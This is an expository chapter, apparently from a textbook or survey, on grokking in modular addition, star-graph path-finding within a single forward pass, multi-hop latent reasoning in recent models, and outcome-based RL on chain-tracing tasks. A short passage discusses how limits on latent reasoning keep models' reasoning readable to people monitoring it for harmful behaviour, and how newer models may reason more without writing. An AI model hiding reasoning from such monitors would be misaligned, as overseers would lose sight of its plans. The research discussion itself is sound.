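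The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against calling every late improvement grokking. Some researchers use the word loosely for any late, sudden rise in performance, including jumps that occur when language models are trained with reinforcement learning, such as those on the Manufactoria puzzles discussed below.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network calculates its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

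The trained network places each number at an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. To choose an answer, it gives each candidate c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k takes five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113 and every cosine equals 1, for a total of 5. With a single slow wave (k = 1), an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With the five waves together, weighted equally, it scores about −2.

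Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five waves made the loss much higher, while deleting everything except the five waves lowered it by 70%. These results are strong evidence that the network uses the rotation method, because they would not both occur if its computation only resembled that method.

They then applied two progress measures to earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the error when the output keeps only the five waves, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the error on training examples when those waves are removed from the output, so it rises as the network depends more on them.

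| Passes through the training data | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat and low | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorizes the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it builds the rotation method, although training and test loss stay flat. Its answers to unseen pairs remain poor because the memorized part still interferes. They improve suddenly when weight decay removes that part, after the rotation method is already in place.

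### Why generalizing takes so long

The best-tested explanation is that two ways of fitting the training data compete. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit (a mechanism inside the network) efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as it stores more examples, while a general circuit needs the same weights for any number of examples but takes longer to learn. The network therefore memorizes first, and weight decay then gradually shifts it to the more efficient general circuit.

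This account implies a critical amount of data, below which memorizing is more efficient than generalizing. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already generalized would lose that ability if it continued training on a small enough subset of the data, and that the strength of weight decay would not affect how much it lost. Experiments confirmed both predictions. They also expected that some networks near the critical amount might stop at a mixture of the two circuits, and at least 6 of 200 runs did, including one that reached 83% accuracy on unseen examples. These results support the theory more strongly than the original grokking curves do, because the theory came before the experiments.

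In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) put more emphasis on the overall size of the weights. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data almost immediately, but it generalizes well only when its weights fall within a narrower range. Weight decay may take a long time to bring them there. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. The two explanations are compatible, since large initial weights are one reason a general circuit might be slow to appear.

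But weight decay can't be the full explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step run did not use it. Varma and colleagues call their explanation incomplete for this reason, and suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized without weight decay or some other form of regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting).

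*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the conflicting results. Without weight decay, grokking sometimes starts and then abruptly stops. As the network grows extremely confident about its training examples, limited numerical precision rounds their gradients to zero, so those examples stop contributing to learning. Some of the apparent need for weight decay may therefore come from rounding errors.

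*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that groks without weight decay. The delay before it generalizes depends on the starting weights, the strength of the useful signal, the regularization and the amount of data relative to the size of the input. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) found that networks trained without weight decay for about ten million steps could later lose their ability to generalize on their original dataset. The efficiency account doesn't predict this, because it assumes weight decay.

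*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find the rotation method just because a network can represent it. The paper traces the choice of waves to statistics of the training data that shape the largest terms of the gradient. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a lottery within each neuron, in which the winning wave depends on the random starting weights and weight decay later removes the others. Researchers still have no unified explanation of grokking, according to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026).

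### Seeing the jump in advance

Parity and grokking both show that a network may be learning while its score is flat. Knowing during the plateau whether a jump is coming would be more useful. We can't use restricted loss for this, because calculating it requires knowing which five waves the finished network will use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues say that even with their measures, they could not predict when the jump would happen.

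More general signals have had mixed results. *ILDR* (2026) reports that the total size of the weights usually changes during or after the jump, too late for a warning. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a measure of the curvature of the loss around the network's path through training. The measure rose 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization in modular arithmetic, but artificially increasing the curvature did not make generalization come sooner. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested an indicator based on the spectrum of the network's internal values, but it failed when the researchers tried to confirm it.

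Ordinary learning curves cannot show whether a run on a plateau will eventually generalize. On one of Power and colleagues' tasks, calculating x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks had memorized their training data but had not generalized after 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. The division run had also generalized very little by then, but it later reached near-perfect accuracy.

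## Path-finding inside a single forward pass

Parity is hard to learn from final answers because a half-finished method scores no better than a guess. A simple path-finding puzzle has the same property, and it lets researchers choose exactly how many steps a solution takes. They can therefore separately measure how long a chain of steps a model can learn from final answers alone (discovery) and how long a chain it can carry out after learning a shorter one (execution). The model has to answer immediately, so every step is latent and happens within a single forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers that produces one token.

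### Tracing a branch back to the centre

The puzzle uses a star graph, which is a central node with several branches of equal length. This one has three branches of three nodes, and its centre is node 5:

- 5 – 8 – 1 – 4
- 5 – 2 – 9 – 7
- 5 – 6 – 3 – 0

The model receives the nine links in random order (9–7, 5–6, 1–4 and so on) rather than grouped by branch, along with the centre and a target, which is the node at the end of one branch. If the target is 7, the model has to output the first node on the way there, which is 2.

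The quickest method is to work backwards. Node 7 links to 9, 9 links to 2, and 2 links to the centre, so the answer is 2. A model that gets only as far as 9 still has to guess among 8, 2 and 6, because the labels are random and the branches all have the same shape. The model could also work forwards from the centre, either following every branch at once or following one to its end and ruling it out if it doesn't reach 7. But these methods also require tracing at least one whole branch, and a model that traces less than that will be right only one time in three.

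The depth of a star graph is the number of nodes on each branch, not counting the centre. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) count m latent steps for a graph of depth m, including the last link back to the centre. They leave out depth two because the answer there is the node next to the target, which a single lookup can find.

### Complete failure and deep search

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the star graph as a task that should be easy for language models but that they fail to learn. They trained two transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on 200,000 graphs. The models had to write the whole path from the centre to the target. Training used teacher forcing, so the models predicted each node from the correct path up to that point. All the models fitted their training data, but on new graphs of the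 same size they were about as accurate as picking a branch at random.

Once a model has the correct first node, it can find each later node with one lookup (2 leads to 9, and 9 leads to 7). Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. To check for it, they gave their models a random neighbour of the centre as the first node. The models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

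The model therefore learns only to do single lookups from the later nodes, so the first node is the only label from which it could learn to trace a branch. Tracing a branch means chaining several operations, and, like the reward in the ten-step task, that label gives no credit for getting only some of them right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the learning time grows exponentially with the number of operations. When they had models write the path in reverse, from the target back to the centre, even models with no earlier training learned the task.

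In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) got a very different result. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict the next node on the way to a goal, using more varied graphs with up to 41 nodes. The examples required looking one to twenty steps ahead, with each distance equally common. After 883 million examples, the model was nearly perfect at every distance. Another model, trained on distances of up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

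Saparov and colleagues worked out the method by altering parts of the network and tracking the effects. In the example above, an early layer would store 9 alongside 7, and 2 alongside 9. The next layer can combine these records and store 2 alongside 7. Each layer can double the distance covered this way, so six layers could in principle cover 64 steps.

Any of several differences between the two experiments might explain the gap. Saparov and colleagues mixed short and long problems, used thousands of times more examples, and let every token draw on every other token. In models like GPT, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the method for following a link depends on whether the next link comes earlier or later in the list.

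Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, tested several of these differences with small GPT-style models. The models failed at depth four even with only two branches, nine nodes and 100 million newly generated examples, so memorization can't explain the failure. Listing the links of each branch in order made the task learnable, so the restriction to earlier tokens accounts for some of the difficulty. But mixing graphs of different lengths also worked without changing the order of the links. So did choosing the target at random from the nodes on a branch, which makes some examples much easier than others.

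Both of these changes left the Clever Hans cheat available, so blocking it isn't necessary. Frydenlund concludes that the training data has to include problems that need only part of the full trace. A theorem discussed below with chain-tracing gives one reason easy examples matter so much. However, none of the changes kept working as the graphs grew. With the original experiment's fixed dataset and other settings, choosing random targets succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

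### One fixed depth for each model

Xu and colleagues removed the easy examples by training each model on graphs with one depth and one number of branches. The only label was the first node of the path. Since the model never wrote the rest of the path, it couldn't use the Clever Hans cheat. They tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches at depth three, then increased the depth one step at a time until the models failed at every branch count.

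To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, they convert accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of branches. Guessing among the centre's neighbours scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model counts as having learned a depth if it beats guessing for at least one branch count, by a margin that luck would produce less than once in 100,000 tests.

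Xu and colleagues used supervised training because reinforcement learning usually lets a model write out its reasoning, and they wanted every step to stay latent. Every example therefore produces a gradient, so the result isn't an exploration failure in the strict sense. They write that models get a learning signal only when they carry out the whole strategy correctly, but it would be more accurate to say that no signal favours tracing half a branch over tracing none of it.

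They first trained a transformer with 1.6 million parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters each and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the puzzle.

| Model | Training graphs | Greatest depth learned | Branch counts learned at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | All five |
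| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | All five |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

Qwen 2.5-7B has thousands of times as many parameters as the small transformer, but it learned no greater depth. Its advantage was handling ten branches.

These results are consistent with the complete failure reported by Bachmann and Nagarajan, who did not test depth three. Their models failed with as few as two branches and a path length of five, as *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes. That length includes the centre, so those graphs have depth four, where the small transformer also fails.

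### A jump that may never come

Training has two stages. In the first, the small transformer learns to name any neighbour of the centre, and its accuracy on new graphs rises to 1/k. In the second, accuracy either jumps to nearly 100% or stays at 1/k, in which case the model goes on to memorize its training graphs and its loss on new graphs rises. The fine-tuned language models follow a similar pattern, and all their failures come in the second stage.

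The plateau at 1/k resembles the one in parity, and again the question is whether longer training would have ended it. Xu and colleagues argue that more data would probably not help, partly because the failure is so abrupt that a model can be perfect at one depth and guess at the next. But parity networks improve just as abruptly once they have trained for long enough, so an abrupt failure doesn't show whether the limit is absolute or the next depth takes much more training.

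The larger models had very little training. At the batch sizes Xu and colleagues list, one pass through the data gives the Qwen models roughly 250 to 310 updates, and GPT-4o was trained on only 100 graphs, ten times each. The small transformer had about 49,000 updates, but on a fixed set of graphs and without weight decay, a technique that often speeds up late generalization. Frydenlund's runs with fresh examples are better evidence that small models are really stuck at depth four. These experiments include no comparable test of the large models at depth six.

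The pattern of successes at depth five also suggests that luck plays a part. Qwen 3-32B learned graphs with four and five branches but failed with two and three, which contain fewer nodes and links. GPT-4o failed only with four branches. If Qwen 3-32B had the same two-in-five chance of success at depth six, there would still be about an 8% chance that all five runs failed. For GPT-4o, which succeeded four times out of five at depth five, that chance would be 0.03%, so its failure at depth six is much harder to explain by luck.

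OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for its newer model GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues could only prompt it, with its hidden reasoning switched off. The prompt included three solved graphs, which showed only the answers and not the nodes in between. GPT-5.4 beat guessing up to depth seven and failed at eight. Xu and colleagues treat seven as a lower limit on what fine-tuning could achieve, because fine-tuning matched or beat prompting for every other model. But the result doesn't measure discovery in their sense, since nobody knows what related problems GPT-5.4 saw during its original training.

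Without examples in the prompt, its official limit was depth five. The strict threshold misses some ability here because the test used just 100 graphs for each branch count. At depth six, no single branch count passed the threshold, but the reported skills correspond to about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with 138 expected from guessing, which is far more than luck would explain.

### Following longer branches than in training

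Xu and colleagues then took the version of each language model that had trained on the hardest graphs it could solve, and tested it at other depths without further training. Qwen 3-32B, trained only at depth five, stayed above chance up to depth eight. Qwen 2.5-7B, trained at depth three, did not manage even one extra step. The figures for GPT-4o are inconsistent. The main text puts its limit four steps beyond its training depth, which the appendix gives as five. That implies a limit of nine, but the abstract gives eight.

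Eight is the safer figure. Whichever figure is used, it means the greatest depth at which the model does detectably better than guessing. The model's performance falls steadily beyond the training depth, so it does not solve eight-step graphs reliably.

The comparison at depth six is still the clearest evidence in the paper that discovery and execution are different problems. GPT-4o only guessed when Xu and colleagues trained it on six-step graphs, but after training on five-step graphs it could solve some six-step graphs, which it had never trained on. So the network could represent a six-step strategy that was at least partly successful, but training directly on six-step graphs failed to find it. Xu and colleagues say the same holds for direct training at depths seven and eight, although their detailed results stop at six.

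Two further observations suggest how the models solve the puzzle. The first concerns attention, which sets how much each token in a transformer draws on the others. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the final token's attention to the links fell on the target's branch. With k branches, this share is 1/k if attention is spread evenly. In the small transformer, it was close to 1/k at depth four, where the model fails, and much higher at depth three with three or more branches, where it succeeds. In the clearest cases, earlier layers attended to the target and later layers to links progressively nearer the centre.

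This fits a strategy of tracing backwards. However, Xu and colleagues did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed, so the evidence is weaker than that from the deletion tests on modular addition. With two branches, the successful model spread its attention evenly. They suggest that it follows one branch forwards and picks the other if the first doesn't reach the target.

The second observation is that many of the wrong answers models give beyond their training depth are nodes on the correct branch, but too far from the centre. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors, and they never appeared in models stuck in the first stage of training. If a model has learned to take exactly two steps back from the target, it will find the right node at depth three and stop one node short at depth four. It would then score below chance, as several models did at greater depths.

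The share of these errors was lower in more capable models. Xu and colleagues suggest that those models learn several strategies at once, but they did not test this.

### Whether capacity sets the limit

Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is discovering the strategy, not having the capacity to run it. They tried doubling and quadrupling the small transformer's eight layers, widening it, and giving it more attention heads (separate attention mechanisms working in parallel). None of these changes got it past depth three, and some made it worse.

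Theory also suggests that eight layers are enough. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a k-layer transformer that can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, or 33 steps for eight layers. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which nodes are connected in graphs up to 3ᴸ steps across. They also show that it learns this method only if most of its training graphs are within that range, and otherwise relies on counting each node's links. These proofs use networks that differ from ordinary language models, for example by letting tokens draw on later ones in the first proof.

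Changing the training objective gives more direct evidence that a network can be capable of a strategy that training on the usual objective doesn't produce. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained ordinary eight-layer transformers on star graphs with five branches and a path length of five. Training only on the next token did not produce perfect accuracy, but also training the model to predict the order in which later tokens would appear did. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that small transformers learn to trace the path backwards when trained to predict two tokens at a time.

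In the most striking contrast, Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the nodes from the target back to the first node, with a label for every step. The Qwen models learned this within about 20 updates and were nearly perfect even at depth twenty. But writing out the path both supplies dense supervision and reduces the work in each forward pass to a single lookup. The result therefore shows that the puzzle is easy with both kinds of help, but it can't show that discovering the strategy was the only obstacle to solving the puzzle without written steps.

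A separate experiment avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues trained the small transformer to write the full path, then removed the first node from the training answers, then the first two, and so on until only the final answer remained, so the network had to do the missing steps internally. With two branches, it reached perfect skill at depth six, whereas training on final answers alone had failed at depth four. The network's size and design and the final task were the same, so for these graphs the obstacle at depth four was clearly discovering the strategy.

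The first of three results that point the other way is the small transformer's failure on graphs with ten branches. At depth three its accuracy was about 6%, while naming a random neighbour of the centre would score 10%, so it had not even learned to name a neighbour reliably. Xu and colleagues call this a capacity limit, and the success of the much larger Qwen models supports that reading. But their larger versions of the small transformer also failed, and the original version solved ten-branch graphs at depths three, five and six when it could write out its steps. Tracing back from the target is easier than choosing among ten neighbours, so this doesn't rule out a capacity limit, but the network can evidently process graphs of that size.

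The compression experiment also failed on harder graphs. With three or more branches, the small transformer could not get past depth three without writing, and at depth seven its accuracy was zero for every branch count. Xu and colleagues again attribute this to limited capacity. But a network that only lacked the capacity for the strategy could still have guessed a neighbour and scored 1/k, so at least part of the failure at depth seven may come from the compression procedure.

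Finally, execution has a ceiling of its own, since even the best fine-tuned models fail a few steps beyond their training depth. This limit doesn't have to come from capacity either. The model that Saparov and colleagues trained on distances up to 12 failed beyond 14, while one with the same design, trained on distances up to 20, succeeded at 20. A model may simply learn a procedure with a limited number of steps because it never needed more. (Failures on inputs longer than those in training are common in other tasks as well, as discussed below with arithmetic.)

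Capacity therefore explains little of the small transformer's failure at depth four, and it can't fully explain GPT-4o's failure at depth six. But it's unclear how deep the large models could go with better training, because Xu and colleagues did not try mixed depths or compression on them.

Learning to search also gets harder as graphs grow, even when the training data includes easy examples. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 copies of an eight-layer model at each graph size, each from different random starting weights. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs got larger. Adding parameters did not reliably reduce the amount of training needed.

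Writing out steps didn't fix this either. When Saparov and colleagues trained models to write out a search that could run into dead ends and turn back, the models still struggled on larger graphs. The backward trace in a star graph is unusually easy to write because it never involves a choice, but the model still has to learn to write it. Frydenlund let models list the nodes of the correct branch in any order before answering. Listing them from the target inwards would have made the puzzle trivial, but the models did not find that order by themselves.

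### Latent steps in newer models

Xu and colleagues infer that, if similar limits hold for other kinds of reasoning, current models have to write out their reasoning to carry out complex plans. This would help people who monitor that reasoning for signs of harmful behaviour. The condition is needed because the star graph is a single artificial puzzle.

The transformer's design is one reason to expect some limit. Information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers, and the result of a late layer can re-enter an early one only through a written token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use this to calculate upper bounds on how long a chain of computation can be in Google's Gemma 3 models without any readable intermediate steps. Experiments with factual questions suggest that models often learn to use very little of the depth the design permits.

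A two-hop question requires a model to find one fact and use it to look up another, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) taught invented facts to models such as GPT-4o, so that the models could not have memorized the combined answer. Without writing anything down, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested two-hop questions on models trained from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Every model answered the one-hop version almost perfectly, but most were close to guessing on two hops, and only the largest reached about 50%.

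Commercial models have improved quickly. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, found that GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Gemini's prompts included filler after the question, a count from 1 to 300 that adds no information about it. Without the filler, Gemini scored 46% and 18%.

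A second test by Greenblatt is closer to the star graph because it doesn't depend on remembered facts. The prompt contained a lookup table for each hop, so the model only had to match entries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was perfect at two and three hops and more than 75% accurate at four when the prompt repeated the problem.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since done considerably better. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) found it much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning, though it still failed some. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (Baert, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on long chains of small calculations, such as b = b − d followed by d = a + 1, and asked only for the final value of one variable. The chain length at which Astra succeeded half the time was about four times that of GPT-5.6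 Sol, the next best, and seven times that of GPT-4.

Some of that lead came from statistical shortcuts that let Astra predict the result of some long chains without doing every step. Baert then designed versions whose operations block the most obvious shortcuts. All the models scored lower on these, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

These tests measure execution in finished models, not how Astra acquired the ability or whether it could learn a six-step strategy from final answers alone. But they make it risky to treat GPT-5.4's seven steps as close to a general limit. Baert raises the possibility that Astra's design lets results pass from late layers back to early ones without writing. However, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that holds for the whole response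 and not just for each token, most of the sevenfold gain would have to come from Astra making better use of the layers it has.

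## Tracing a chain step by step, and why easy examples matter

Training models to write out the path made the star graph easy, but it gave them both room to write and feedback on each step. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a model that can write any number of steps but is rewarded only for its final answer. They prove that, in a simplified setting, whether the model learns in a reasonable time depends on whether some of its training problems are short.

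### Two chains and one reward

The task uses two separate chains of n nodes each, with links that point one way. With n = 4, a problem might look like this:

- 3 → 7 → 1 → 5
- 8 → 2 → 6 → 4

The model receives the six links in any order (2→6, 7→1, 8→2 and so on), then a starting node. It has to name the last node in the starting node's chain. For example, if it starts at 3, the answer is 5. It writes one node at a time, and the attempt ends as soon as it writes 5 or 4, the ends of the two chains. The reward is 1 if it reaches the correct end and 0 otherwise.

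Writing 7, 1, 5 earns the reward, but so does writing 2, 7, 8, 5, because nothing checks the nodes in between. All problems with the same n have the same number of links, so their difficulty depends only on the starting node. The model needs one step if it starts at node 1 and three if it starts at node 3.

Ran-Milo and colleagues first prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, whatever its weights, cannot always answer immediately once the chains are long enough. The proof assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The conjecture implies that circuits of fixed depth can't do certain calculations that circuits can do if their depth grows slowly with the input. One such calculation is combining a long list of rearrangements of five objects, which they rewrite as a chain-tracing problem.

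This theorem rules out perfect accuracy but still allows high accuracy. At n = 4, its lower bound on the error rate would be about one in 240,000, and the bound is even weaker for longer chains. The theorem is therefore compatible with the six-layer model of Saparov and colleagues, which traced paths of up to twenty steps without writing out any steps.

If the model can write its steps, one layer is enough. At each step it only has to find the link that begins at the current node and write the node at the other end. But Ran-Milo and colleagues also construct a one-layer transformer that earns almost full reward with a very slow method. It usually steps backwards, sometimes steps forwards and almost never changes chain, so it moves back and forth along the correct chain until it happens to reach the end. Outcome reward gives both methods nearly the same score, so it's not obvious that training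 would find the direct one.

### Polynomial time with short problems, exponential time without

The main positive result concerns a mixture of short and long problems. Suppose a share c of the training problems start within k steps of the end, and the rest start much further away. Then training produces a model that steps forward with probability at least 1 − ε, from any position on either chain, within a time of

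t = O( n² / (c ε²) )

Here k and the starting model are fixed, and t is training time, treated as continuous to approximate many small updates. Halving the share of short problems doubles the bound, and halving the permitted error rate quadruples it. The result covers starting positions that never appeared in training, and training finds the direct method.

The negative result applies when every training problem starts at least m steps from the end, with m a fixed fraction of n. In that case, the probability of any set of outputs changes by less than ε for all times up to

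t = ε · 2^Ω(m)

where Ω(m) means at least some constant times m. The wait therefore grows exponentially with the length of the shortest training problem.

The simplified formula for the positive result leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with k. The full bound is also proportional to 1/c₀ᵏ⁺², where c₀ is a lower limit on the untrained model's chance of stepping forward. If c₀ is 1/4, raising k from four steps to ten multiplies the bound by 4⁶, or 4,096. The short problems therefore have to be short enough for the untrained model to solve fairly often.

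The guarantee applies to single steps, and small error rates add up over a long chain. To keep the chance of a wrong step anywhere in the chain constant, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. The bound then grows as n⁴ instead of n², which is much faster but still polynomial.

### A walker that ends up on either side

The proof treats the untrained model as a walker that usually moves to a neighbouring node but sometimes jumps to a distant node on either chain. The two chains look alike to it, so after a long jump it's equally likely to finish at either end. Its chance of success is therefore

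S = (1 − h) · S₀ + h/2

where h is the chance of at least one long jump before the end, and S₀ is the chance of success if there are none. The longer the route, the closer h gets to 1 and S gets to one half.

The effect is easy to calculate for a simpler walker that steps forward with probability p and otherwise jumps to a random place. If it starts m steps from the end, then S = 1/2 + pᵐ/2. The table shows how much the reward changes when p increases.

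| Steps to the end | Success when p = 50% | Success when p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 68% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 50.05% | 50.3% |
| 20 | 50.00005% | 50.002% |

The improvement raises the success rate by five percentage points one step from the end, but by only about 0.002 points twenty steps from the end. A trainer that estimates success by sampling would need close to a billion attempts before random variation became as small as that difference.

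The obstacle is credit assignment, not exploration, and it resembles the one in parity. The learner earns the reward about half the time, so in GRPO a group of eight attempts would almost always contain both successes and failures. But because most of the successes would come from luck, the update would carry almost no information about which steps to repeat.

Short problems help because the same rule works everywhere on the chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues' one-layer model chooses the next node based on the current node and the links, regardless of how far it has come, so learning to step forward near the end also makes it step forward at the beginning. Long problems then start to provide a signal too. Once p reaches 95%, the simple walker solves 68% of twenty-step problems, and raising p by another point adds about four points to its success rate.

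### How much the proof builds in

The proof covers a transformer with one layer of linear attention, a simplified form without the usual normalization. Training changes only the weights that decide which links the model attends to. The other weights are fixed so that attending to a link promotes the nodes at both ends of it, and the model can't write the same node twice in a row. If the model is at 7, attending to the link 7→1 therefore promotes only 1, while attending to 3→7 promotes only 3. Training only has to teach the model to attend to links that begin at the current node.

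The proof also requires the starting model to favor the correct direction already, stepping forward more often than backward by a fixed margin. Ran-Milo and colleagues justify this by pointing out that developers apply reinforcement learning to models with some skill from earlier training. Part of the strategy is therefore in place before the training that the proof analyzes. The proof also uses exact gradients, while real training estimates them from samples. This makes the negative result stronger in one respect, since training would take exponentially long even without sampling noise.

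In experiments with one-layer transformers, Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped the initial lean, trained all the weights from small random values and estimated gradients from sampled attempts. When starting nodes were spread evenly along the chain, the models solved 100% of problems on chains of 4 and 8 nodes and 99.3% on chains of 12. They took the direct route in 100% of attempts on chains of 4 nodes, 99.3% on chains of 8 and 94.2% on chains of 12.

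The researchers then used chains of five nodes, removed the starting nodes closest to the end from the training problems, and tested the models on the longest route. The models learned more slowly and reached lower final accuracy, even though a larger share of the training problems now matched the test.

A model trained only on starting nodes one to four steps from the end did better still. On chains of 12 nodes, it solved every test problem by the direct route, including those that needed eleven steps. However, its training inputs had always contained all 22 links, so the longer test problems had longer routes but inputs of the same size. The next section covers longer inputs, which are a harder test.

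### Equations with answers of 0 or 1

Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the idea on two ordinary language models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each problem listed equations such as x₃ = (x₄ + 1) mod 2 for 15 variables, in random order, and asked for the value of one variable. An equation could depend on two other variables, so the dependencies could branch. The depth of a problem was the length of the longest chain of equations leading to the answer, which was at most 14.

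The models were trained with GRPO for 800 updates. They were rewarded for giving a correct answer in the required format and got no feedback on their reasoning. The table shows their accuracy on 1,000 problems of depth 14.

| Depth of training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Ran-Milo and colleagues call training on the hardest problems alone a failure. A score of 52.9% is close to chance, because every answer is 0 or 1 and a model that guesses scores about 50%. With 1,000 test problems, guessing would often produce a score two or three points away from that. So 50% is the right baseline for a model that has learned only to answer in the required format, and neither model trained only on the hardest problems clearly beat it. A model that had not yet learned the format could score even lower.

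An earlier version of the paper used ordinary integers instead of binary answers, so a guess was rarely right. Qwen2.5-3B stayed near zero throughout training on the hardest problems alone, but reached 95.7% when trained on a mixture of all depths. Adding easier problems therefore let the same model learn both when it almost never earned the reward for a correct answer and when it could earn it half the time by guessing.

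The mixtures contain more varied problems as well as easier ones, so variety might explain the gains. To check this, Ran-Milo and colleagues compared training sets with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems. Qwen2.5-3B scored 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, where 15 is the hardest, but 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. This is good evidence that the gain came from the easier problems. Hard-only training also gave 52.9%, which would happen if both models gave the same answer to every question.

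The second setting used a much smaller model, with 100 million parameters. It had already been trained on worked solutions to arithmetic word problems of two to ten operations, and the test problems needed twenty. After 200 updates on twenty-operation problems alone, the model solved 43% of the test problems. It solved 85% after training on a mixture of ten to twenty operations, and 79% when the mixture left out the twenty-operation problems.

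These figures are pass@128, a much more lenient test than the single attempt in the equation experiment. Without a score for the model before reinforcement learning, it's hard to say whether 43% is an improvement. The difference between training sets is more informative, and it remained when the researchers matched the number of levels. Training on levels 10, 13, 17 and 20 gave 80.2%, compared with 48.2% for levels 17 to 20. A ten-operation problem counts as easy here only because the model had already learned to solve problems of that length.

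Training on very easy problems alone also failed. In the earlier version with integers, Qwen2.5-3B learned problems of one to four steps almost perfectly but scored 1.2% on problems of fourteen steps. When trained on one to nine steps instead, it scored 80.6%. Only 7.3% of outputs from the model trained on one to four steps followed the required format, so in most cases it didn't give a usable answer.

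The one-layer transformer, by contrast, went from four steps to eleven without a mistake. This may be because a one-layer model can do little except learn a rule for single steps, while a large language model can solve a four-step problem in several ways that fail on longer problems.

### Gaps in the ladder

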